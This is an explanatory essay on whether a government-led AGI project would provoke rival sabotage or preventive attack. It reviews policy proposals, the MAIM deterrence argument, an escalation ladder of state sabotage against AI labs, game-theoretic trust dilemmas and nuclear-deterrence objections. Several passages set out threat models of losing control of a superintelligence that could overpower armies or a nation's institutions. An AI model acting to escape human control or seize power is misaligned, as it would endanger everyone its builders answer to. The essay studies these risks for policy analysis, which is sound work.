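# Would a National AGI Project Provoke Sabotage or Preventive Attack?

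## What a national AGI project would be and who has proposed one

A national AGI project is a program, led or controlled by one government, that pools chips, staff and money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something stronger. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Since 2024, several American writers and one congressional commission have predicted or called for such a project. They usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Critics reply that rivals, above all China, would see the project as a bid for dominance and would sabotage or attack it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper, is the best-known version of this argument.

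The fear is less about AGI itself than about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people in the field expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because an AI that can do the work of AI researchers could speed up the design of its successors. The first state to have superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. Nobody knows whether this would happen, but the usual arguments for and against a national project both start from the belief that it could.

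For now, frontier AI companies do this work. These are firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Training takes compute, or processing power, which comes from huge numbers of specialized chips running for weeks or months. The chips sit in data centers, large buildings with a heavy supply of electricity and cooling. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model without paying for the training. A hostile state could therefore either damage the data centers or steal the weights.

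### Attack, sabotage, theft and deterrence

A state launches a preventive attack when it uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, although the rival is not about to attack. Israel did this in 1981, when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before the reactor began operating. In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker believes the other side is about to strike and tries to strike first. The usual example is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, while Egyptian troops were massing in Sinai.

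Sabotage is covert or deniable damage, whether cyber or physical, that stops short of open military attack. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010. Theft gives the thief a copy but leaves the victim's project running, as when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Deterrence works through a threat. The United States and the Soviet Union never fired nuclear weapons at each other during the Cold War, and the standard explanation is that each expected ruinous retaliation.

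Most of the argument about AGI concerns preventive attack and sabotage. A rival would worry about what a finished AI system could do, since a half-finished one threatens nobody today.

### Three forms a project could take

In a closed state compound, the government employs the researchers, owns the data centers and isolates both from the outside world. The model is Los Alamos, the secluded New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the atomic bomb. Seclusion would hide less today. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), contrasts the wartime laboratories with an AI race that relies on known mathematics and model designs. The advantage now lies in refinements and access to chips.

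A government could instead push the leading companies to merge under its direction. Their staff, chips and model weights would go into one organization, while shareholders might keep a claim on the profits. This would be full consolidation, in which one project replaces a country's competing developers. The government would not have to nationalize the companies, since it could press them through its control of contracts, permits and export licenses.

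In the mildest form, the state runs its own program, or pays contractors to run it, while private companies go on building and selling their own models. Such a program could still aim at AGI, but it would not end the domestic race and might simply add another competitor.

### Aschenbrenner, the Commission and Gladstone AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea in June 2024 with *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. His main claim is a forecast that the US government will take AI more seriously as it grows more capable, and that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. He compares the shift to March 2020, when the United States went from playing down Covid to locking down and spending trillions of dollars within weeks. He says the trigger might be an alarming demonstration, such as an AI helping novices make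 biological weapons, or the discovery that Chinese intelligence had infiltrated the leading labs.

The labs would then merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's). Congress would pay for chips and power on a vast scale, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. In the terms used above, this is a merger with a compound at its center. Aschenbrenner does not think it requires literal nationalization. He imagines something like a joint venture of AI labs, cloud providers and the government, on terms similar to the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

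Aschenbrenner assumes the project will be in danger of attack and treats this as a security problem. He writes that the data centers will need protection "against adversary sabotage, or outright attack", and that whoever runs the project will have to fend off the Chinese Communist Party. He does not treat the project as a cause of the attacks. He does propose that the United States share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against countries that gave up their own projects, an offer that might calm some rivals.

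Five months later the idea reached Congress through the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor the security side of trade with China. The Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved, makes 32 recommendations. The first is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The specific measures it proposes are more modest than that suggests. Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that has suppliers fill urgent defense orders first.

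Those measures would not merge the companies or confine their researchers to a compound. They fit best with a public program that works through contractors, and the Commission left the rest of the design open. The goal is more ambitious, because the Commission uses AGI to mean systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is close to superintelligence as the term is used here, and a Chinese official who read the recommendation could reasonably see it as a plan to build such systems first. The recommendation contains nothing about how China might respond. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a guest essay published in AI Frontiers the following spring, addressed that omission and warned of strikes or sabotage against American AI infrastructure.

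In April 2025, Gladstone AI, a US firm that works on AI and national security, published the most detailed plan, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, lab researchers and data center builders. They redacted parts of the text. They settle on a public-private partnership, probably under the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, physical security and nonproliferation. But most of the energy, defense and security specialists they consulted, including people in government, doubted that the department could run frontier research day to day.

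The government could not easily pay for the whole project either. Harris and Harris put the expected infrastructure spending of the largest cloud companies in 2025 at $300 billion, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. They therefore propose keeping private investors in the project by giving them a share of the revenue from any model it could safely sell. Public money would cover security, oversight and research on keeping the AI under control, which investors have little reason to fund. The hardware would go into new data centers at remote sites with vetted staff.

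Harris and Harris discuss attack far more explicitly than the Commission does. They expect China to know about the project from the start, speed up its own work and disrupt the American effort in any way it can. They can imagine escalation as far as nuclear war, but consider mutual sabotage more likely. They think such sabotage is "just as likely" if private companies carry on without a national project. One reason they give for a remote site is to spare bystanders if someone attacks it. Much of the support for these judgments comes from anonymous interviews, which outsiders cannot check.

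Harris and Harris also want their project to take part from the first day in offensive operations to delay Chinese AI development. Under their proposal, China would face both a fast-growing rival laboratory and a campaign against its own laboratories. Any estimate of how China would react to a national project depends on whether the project includes such a campaign.

### Why the Genesis Mission does not qualify

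The closest thing to an official national AGI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and describes the United States as being in a race for global technology dominance.

The work the order requires is narrower. The Department of Energy must build a platform that combines its national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data, and AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. Companies can join through research agreements, and the department has to settle who owns what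 they invent.

So a government leads the program, and the program pools some chips, staff and data. But its purpose doesn't fit the definition, because the order is about AI for scientific discovery and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The program also leaves the frontier companies separate and competing with one another. Scientific American reported that the order set no defined budget, which is hard to reconcile with a crash program on the wartime scale.

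The "Scientific Superintelligence Lab", which the U.S. Department of Energy's Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office gives as its mission, is harder to classify. The plan is to curate data from the national laboratories and use them to build foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks) and "self-driving laboratories", in which software and robots carry out experiments. A system could excel at that work without being able to plan a military campaign or write a better version of itself. This is superintelligence in name only, although the name might still alarm a foreign analyst.

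### What the Manhattan Project analogy assumes

Calling something a Manhattan Project implies that a state starts the work, pays for it and owns the result. It also implies secrecy, a clear endpoint (a working bomb, in the original case) and an enemy racing to reach it first. The race was questionable even then, since Germany had given up on a full-scale bomb program in 1942, three years before the first American test.

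The assumption about ownership is the weakest for AI. Daniel Poneman, a former US deputy energy secretary, wrote in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment are all private. The sums involved support his point. The guest essay at AI Frontiers puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $30 billion in today's money, while the investors in Stargate, a single private data center venture, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. The assumptions of secrecy and monopoly look doubtful too. A commentary at China-US Focus contrasts the closed wartime program with a world in which technology, talent and capital cross borders, and concludes that no country can monopolize technology any longer.

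The comparison is still useful in some ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, found researchers drawing on nuclear history for four purposes: the early governance of a new technology, international security, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules. It concludes that such analogies can inform policy even where the technologies differ a great deal. For example, a lesson about inspections may still apply to AI even if a lesson about who should own the laboratories does not.

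In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a War on the Rocks article, nuclear policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She says analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: who holds command, what safety involves in each field, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She writes that examining these closely reveals the real security risks of frontier AI and shows that the US government needs "space and time" to deal with them, which a race is unlikely to provide.

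Gibbons does grant the analogy one merit, that it draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a powerful model. But missiles could kill multitudes within half an hour, whereas a released model does its damage later, through the people who misuse it. Gibbons cites two other writers for the point that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of such a capability. Her worry does not settle who should be in charge. Aschenbrenner uses much the same worry to argue for a government project, even though that project would replace several chains of command with one.

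### The position in December 2026

Private companies still lead frontier AI, and no government has declared a project that meets the definition. The historian Adam Tooze sees this private origin as the technology's new and alarming feature. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that historical analogies console because they imply a happy ending, in which someone managed the nuclear arms race and the West won the Cold War. Caixin's version for Chinese readers, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project"), traces AI to the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising algorithms.

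China has not declared such a project either, though companies and the state are less clearly separate there. Harris and Harris cite an announced investment of one trillion yuan (about $137 billion at market exchange rates) in AI infrastructure, which they think could be a first step toward a coordinated national strategy. They also cite reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had some employees hand in their passports, and that would-be investors had to go through a provincial Communist Party committee first. This is evidence of state funding and supervision, but it does not amount to a single pooled effort to build AGI.

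The safety argument for replacing the companies with a single project is that it could slow down without losing to a domestic competitor if a system looked dangerous, protect its model weights better against theft, and answer to a public chain of command.

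## The argument that such a project invites attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a rival would disable a national superintelligence project before it succeeded. They expect China to notice the project and decide that its own survival is at stake. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, when they published the paper.

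### Three rejected strategies

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reach this view by ruling out three strategies. Under the hands-off strategy, the government would not require safety tests from AI companies, restrict who can buy chips or stop developers from publishing model weights. Its supporters believe AI helps defenders more than attackers, so weights in hostile hands would do little harm. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think attackers have the advantage in bioterrorism and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

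Under a moratorium, the major powers would halt development once AI crossed a danger threshold, such as the ability to hack computers. The paper predicts that this would fail because armed forces want those abilities and none of the powers could check that the others had stopped.

Under the monopoly strategy, one project tries to gain sole control of advanced AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang briefly mention an international version, a "CERN for AI" modeled on the European physics laboratory, but say policymakers have shown less interest in it. They focus on the AI "Manhattan Project" that the US-China Commission recommended, which they picture as a compound in the American desert. The government would send AI chips there under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it direct industrial output. Many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, because so much of the field's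 talent is Chinese. Satellites could easily spot the compound, and missiles could reach it.

The desert compound that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe is the most concentrated kind of project. Aschenbrenner's secure site resembles it more closely than the Commission's proposal does. A looser program that worked through contractors at many sites would be harder to single out.

In the Lawfare podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks says that nobody could secretly build a trillion-dollar data center in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing. He calls a Manhattan Project for AI "extremely escalatory".

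### Danger in success and in failure

If the United States built a superintelligence and kept control of it, it could develop weapons that China could not match, perhaps including a missile defense good enough to neutralize China's nuclear deterrent. If the builders lost control, an AI that could overpower the American armed forces would endanger China too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that China would have reason to stop the project whether or not it trusted American engineers to keep the system under control.

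Both dangers are greatest if AI improves very fast. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI systems doing AI research without human help and designing their own successors. In the podcast, Hendrycks imagines a company with about 200 researchers suddenly having 100,000 world-class ones, all working at 100 times human speed. A small lead could become a huge one before rivals caught up, and the humans in charge would have little time to check what their systems were doing.

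A project could also produce a useful, controllable system that left the balance of power roughly unchanged. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang include this case in a tree of possible outcomes and still count it as dangerous, because China would condemn the attempt itself as a bid for monopoly. The tree first divides on whether China disables the project. If China does not, the tree divides on which country pulls ahead, whether that country controls the recursion and whether it gets a "superweapon". Two branches end in escalation, two in omnicide (the death of everyone), one with the United States crushed and one with the United States crushing China.

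Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call extreme escalation the typical outcome. This is their judgment, since they assign no probabilities to the tree's branches. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, finds the tree too pessimistic. He argues that China would have to take superintelligence seriously enough to risk war before anyone had built it. He adds that states have rarely launched such strikes, even when doing so would have made strategic sense, and that a successful strike doesn't automatically lead to escalation.

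### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the same reasoning applies to every great power. Each would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because it expected rivals to disable the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and consider it the default, since training depends on huge data centers and most AI companies are easy to spy on. They arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, from mildest to most severe:

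| Rung | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads developers' workplace messages; gets into staff devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Steals model weights; quietly degrades training; makes chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Launches cyberattacks on data centers or power plants; deletes code |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centers or the power plants that supply them |
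| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centers at once; threatens targets unrelated to AI |

They doubt that anyone would need to escalate to a physical attack. Training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so the victim of covert sabotage may blame a disappointing model on bad luck. Stealing a model's weights fits awkwardly at the same level of escalation as sabotage, since it damages nothing and might make China less inclined to attack.

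The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. MAD depends on retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state would act before the other side had the capability. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this approach with American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. They call it preemption, though "prevention" is more exact.

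This difference lets Hendrycks and Khoja set aside some objections drawn from nuclear strategy. A government has to know who attacked it before it can retaliate, but they point out that the risk of sabotage may deter a project even if nobody could trace the saboteur.

But the threat is also weaker. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argue that a government defying a threat to its AI project may lose only the project, which it would also lose by giving in, whereas defying a nuclear threat puts its cities at risk. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting the project would take money and time, and that a state continuing despite repeated warnings would give its rivals grounds for harsher steps. Deterrence would then depend mostly on the fear of a wider conflict.

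### The argument in five premises

Applied to a national AGI project, the argument has five premises:

1. A rival believes that the project threatens its survival.
2. The rival can see the project and recognize what it is for.
3. The rival can stop the project or seriously delay it.
4. The rival prefers attack to the alternatives, such as racing, stealing the technology or bargaining.
5. A government project makes attack more likely than competing companies already do.

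For the argument to predict an attack, the rival must believe the first four premises, but they need not be true. Chinese leaders might attack because they overestimate both the threat and their own ability to remove it. Hendrycks makes a stronger claim in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), his post announcing the paper. He writes that a Manhattan Project for AI "would be destructively sabotaged by rival states". That claim also requires the attack to succeed.

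Deterrence also requires the builder to expect an attack and prefer to back down. According to Mowshowitz, each power must take superintelligence seriously and be confident that at least one rival does too. It must also expect that rival to try to stop it, and expect the attempt either to succeed or to end in total war. If American leaders doubted any of this, they might go ahead with the project, and China might then carry out an attack that a clearer threat would have made unnecessary.

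Even if any superintelligence project were certain to be attacked, it would not follow that a government should leave AGI to private companies. That conclusion also requires premise 5, that a government project adds to the danger, and a judgment that the added danger outweighs the safety gains. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives premise 5 the least support. On this argument, China fears superintelligence, which a company could also build. Hendrycks and Khoja say the danger comes from superintelligence races in general, and their evidence that someone will attempt a recursion comes from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, both private companies.

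Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention features that might set a government project apart, notably its declared aim of strategic monopoly and its single conspicuous site. But they don't compare the risk of attack on that project with the risk to several companies racing toward the same technology.

### The Manhattan Trap

Three months before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Katzke and Futerman (2024) made a related argument in *The Manhattan Trap* that requires the reader to accept less. Advocates of a race, they say, believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that anyone who holds both beliefs should be afraid to race, but they do not defend either belief themselves.

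If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, then China would have every reason to treat an American project as a threat to its existence. It might judge a limited attack, by cyber or conventional means or even with tactical nuclear weapons, less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and think none of them helps:

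- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no rival to beat.
- The United States might hide how far it had got. Katzke and Futerman doubt that it could, given the energy, construction and staff involved.
- China might expect to win the race itself. But then the race would be close, and the United States would have no spare time to make its system safe.

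Secrecy causes a further problem. If Chinese spies can get into the project, China can copy the work and keep up, but if they can't, China has more reason to use force.

Two more dangers follow from the assumption of a decisive advantage. A lead that large probably requires AI to improve very quickly, and its builders would find it hardest to control during that period. A system that could defeat any foreign army could also defeat the courts, Congress and armed forces of the country that built it, so the few people in charge could seize power. According to the guest essay at AI Frontiers, a shortened version of the same paper, a state would have to avoid an attack, then keep control of the AI, and then keep its own political system intact.

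This argument works well against someone like Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to bring military dominance. It is weaker against someone who wants a national project for economic reasons or to improve safety. The claim that the United States has no reason to race if China is unaware also assumes that American motives are purely defensive. American leaders might want dominance for its own sake, or want to finish before China became aware.

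Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which states that fell behind in an AI race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, since the players had nothing to lose.

### The trust dilemma

A pessimist could accept all of this and still expect a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off than if they had held back. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence is so dangerous to build that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

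| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| US races | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So there are two stable outcomes, one where both race and one where neither does, and both countries prefer the second.

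The payoffs also determine how much trust the United States needs in order to hold back. If China holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could hold even if verification were far from perfect.

The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone, which is set at 2. If it were 9, the United States would need to be more than 50 percent confident that China will hold back in order to hold back too. At 10 or above, no amount of confidence would be enough. If both countries value racing alone at more than 10, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

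A state may well value winning alone that highly. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security rather than domination, a view known as defensive realism. Offensive realists, such as the political scientist John Mearsheimer, think great powers seek as much power as they can get because they can never be sure of one another's intentions. A government with that aim might accept a large risk of disaster for a chance at permanent supremacy.

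One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows that even a defensive state may build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build it and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't, and they regard a Chinese superintelligence as no better than a loss of control. A government that cares only about survival will then build it, because 10 percent is less than 20, even though it is 80 percent confident that China would hold back. It would need to be more than 90 percent confident to hold back itself, whereas 11 percent is enough in the table.

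The example leaves out the risk of war. A 15 percent chance of a ruinous attack, added to the 10 percent chance of losing control, would make holding back the safer choice again. So whether the powers face a trust dilemma depends partly on how likely an attack is. The table can't be used to estimate that likelihood, because its low payoff for racing alone is already based on the assumption that the racer will probably meet with disaster.

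### Predicting sabotage and recommending the threat of it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, and will carry out the threat if necessary. They also recommend preserving this threat, because they think a standoff is safer than an unrestrained race. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls the prediction descriptive MAIM and the recommendation normative MAIM in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

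Writers who agree that such a project could provoke attacks disagree about what to do. Aschenbrenner expects attacks and wants to defend against them. Katzke and Futerman also think a race could bring attacks, but they favor an agreement not to build superintelligence, which they believe states would keep mainly because breaking it could lead to war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states would break any such agreement unless they faced a threat of force.

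A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* complained that the paper repeatedly presented what its authors wanted as inevitable. The complaint has some merit, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that MAIM is already the default but also want states to agree not to fortify their data centers. Such an agreement would seem unnecessary if fortification were hopeless. They answer that even a rumor of fortification could frighten a rival into acting.

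Versions of the argument also differ on how far states would go. In the summary that Hendrycks posted, states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects, while in another version they threaten to do so. The prediction was not based on anything Chinese officials had said. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think China was paying attention to the idea yet.

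### Delaney's estimate

Delaney puts numbers on the prediction. He assumes that the United States leads and China considers sabotage, though he notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it has less chance of catching up. His estimate has three steps:

- He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power.
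- If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months.
- If both of those hold, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying 70, 60 and 60 percent gives about 25 percent, which Delaney presents as the chance that threats or acts of sabotage slow AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, that chance should be higher, because his second step already includes a six-month delay and the first two steps alone give 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance of both a delay and the United States backing down.

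The inputs are one researcher's judgments, and the result is sensitive to small changes in them. Raising each input by ten percentage points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent.

The 25 percent is the chance that the United States gives way to avoid a war, not the chance of war itself. The chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down is about 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Even that might not lead to war, because the attacks Delaney has in mind start with cyberattacks, and the severe ones are much less likely. The United States might repair the damage and continue the project under better protection.

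Delaney's estimate is also not about government projects. He treats the United States as a single decision-maker, though he acknowledges that private companies make many of the key choices. He defends this simplification by arguing that Washington would probably take more control if China began to attack. In that case the government's role would grow in response to attacks, whereas critics of a national project worry that the project would cause them. Measuring that effect would require comparing the chances of attack with and without a national project, and Delaney estimates neither.

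## Would a rival believe its survival was at stake?

The argument holds only if Chinese leaders believe that an American AGI project could end Communist Party rule or leave China at the mercy of the United States. That fear usually depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) follow a forthcoming work by Coates and count an advantage as decisive only if it covers every form of power and lasts indefinitely.

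This requires much more than ordinary superiority. The United States is far stronger than North Korea but couldn't stop it from building nuclear weapons.

### From a small lead to military superiority

The usual route to such an advantage starts with an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research and a small lead grows into a large one. The leader then has to turn that lead into economic, industrial and finally military strength.

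Suppose the United States automates AI research six months before China does, and automation makes its progress ten times faster. By the time China reaches the same point, the United States will have made five years of progress at the old pace. If automation makes research only one and a half times faster, the lead grows from six months to nine, which is unlikely to frighten China into starting a war.

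Delaney thinks a large speedup is possible, because chip production and algorithms have much room to improve. The leader could also use its AI to interfere with its rival's projects. But he stresses that the threat to China depends on the gap between its AI and that of the United States. China would have little to fear if its systems stayed nearly as good, even if the United States built a superintelligence a week earlier.

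The last step, from a better AI to a change in the balance of power, gets less attention than it should. The AI still has to produce something that changes that balance, and weapons need factories, materials and tests. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes writes that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance. The system would have to do specific, valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Weisiger expects AGI to bring military advantages but is unsure what they would be.

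### The nuclear objection

Even a much stronger United States would face Chinese nuclear weapons. As long as China can retaliate after a first strike, the United States cannot impose its will on China by force without risking American cities. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether AGI would break the deterrence that held during the Cold War.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined whether AI could take this ability away in a 2025 article for Foreign Affairs. They discussed it in 80,000 Hours' *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*, a podcast episode whose title gives the conclusion. An attacker would have three ways to escape retaliation:

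- It could find and destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, including those on submarines and mobile launchers.
- It could disable the command-and-control networks that carry the order to fire.
- It could build missile defenses good enough to stop whatever the enemy still managed to launch.

An attacker could combine a first strike with missile defenses, but together they would have to work almost perfectly. The Pentagon has forecast that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. If a first strike destroyed 98 percent of 1,000 warheads, 20 would survive. If missile defenses then stopped 80 percent of those, four would still get through. Even destroying 99 percent and intercepting 90 percent of the rest would let one through on average. The attacker would also have to be confident of these figures beforehand, without having tried the plan against real Chinese forces.

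This arithmetic treats each warhead as a separate problem, but one hidden flaw in command and control could disable the whole arsenal. If a superintelligence did defeat a nuclear power, an attack on command and control seems the most likely way. Delaney replies that a state can "air-gap" its nuclear networks, or physically disconnect them from outside systems. He also considers swarms of tiny drones that jam missile launchers, and expects that dozens of warheads might survive such an attack.

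The number of surviving warheads needed to deter an attack depends on what the attacker is willing to lose. Patell and Guest report that, by Coates's standard, a state has a decisive advantage only if the expected harm from retaliation falls below an unacceptably disastrous level. That requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once, and Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not bring a decisive advantage.

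AI could also help the defender. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist's view that AI may improve military deception and become a "fog of war machine". Missiles would then be harder to find. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) replies that a large AI lead could undermine the nuclear standoff. Military planners have long studied counterforce attacks, which target the enemy's nuclear forces. Pimpale notes that a successful one could start and end a war within hours.

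Geist and Pimpale may both be right, under different conditions. Better hiding can offset better searching when the two countries have similar AI, but a country that is years ahead may be better at both. So the nuclear objection is strong if the American lead is modest, and weaker if it is the runaway lead that advocates of a race have in mind.

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) turns the objection into a dilemma. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, countries will take serious risks to preserve their ability to strike back. They might, for example, keep their missiles ready to launch at the first warning of an attack. In that case, an American project could be dangerous well before it produced a usable weapon.

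### Losing power without losing a war

Nuclear weapons deter invasion, but they don't protect a government from every threat. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it collapsed in 1991. Stokes lists five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China, and only one of them is new military capabilities. The others are faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, political effects at home and abroad, and loss of control of the AI itself.

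A Chinese leader could therefore trust the country's missiles and still fear for the Party. If the American economy grew to several times the size of China's, it could draw away China's trading partners and allies. American AI could also run very persuasive influence campaigns inside China. Delaney's definition of defeat is broad enough to cover these cases.

But economic decline takes years and may reverse, so it is a weaker reason to risk nuclear war than the prospect of being disarmed. The United States might also choose not to use its advantage. Delaney distinguishes between being able to defeat China and being able to do so with almost no harm to the United States. A confrontation could reduce American trade and distract the country from its own growth, and a few surviving missiles could still threaten American cities.

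### Acting on a mistaken belief

Chinese leaders could act on a mistaken fear. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, but they still think the fear of one could lead to war. In the worst case, which they call "trampling", the United States uses its advantage to destroy another country's independence. To be sure of being trampled, a rival would have to believe that AI can provide such an advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would want to use it that way.

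Doubts about each of these three conditions compound. If Chinese leaders thought each was 80 percent likely given the ones before it, they would see about a 51 percent chance of being destroyed. At 50 percent each, the chance would be about 13 percent. Some governments might take terrible risks to avoid a 13 percent chance of destruction, but that is far from the certainty assumed in simpler versions of the argument.

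RAND has some evidence that beliefs of this kind affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of exercises about how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. However, the exercises dealt with American choices, and participants didn't face the consequences of their recommendations. The exercises also can't show whether the belief made participants more aggressive or whether hawkish participants were more inclined to hold it.

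China could also make the opposite mistake and worry too little. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. Good spies wouldn't necessarily correct this, because they can report what a laboratory has built but not how that work will affect the balance of power. This is partly why he gives the first premise a probability of only 70 percent.

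### Fear that the Americans would lose control

Fear of American dominance and fear of a loss of control would each give China a reason to stop the project, but they call for different responses.

Chinese missiles might deter an American president, but there is no reason to assume they would deter an AI with no city or population to protect. An American promise not to attack China would not remove this danger. Stealing the model's weights could help China keep up with the United States, but it would also put the same dangerous system in a second country. An attack on American data centers would achieve little if China then built a similar system. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown.

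Making AI controllable would reduce the fear that it will escape human control, but it could increase the fear of American dominance, because a superintelligence could then reliably obey Washington. A national project that publicized its safety work might therefore alarm Chinese generals even if it reassured Chinese scientists.

The fear of losing control of AGI also gives China no special reason to object to a government project. A reckless company would be just as dangerous, and a single project that could slow down might be less dangerous.

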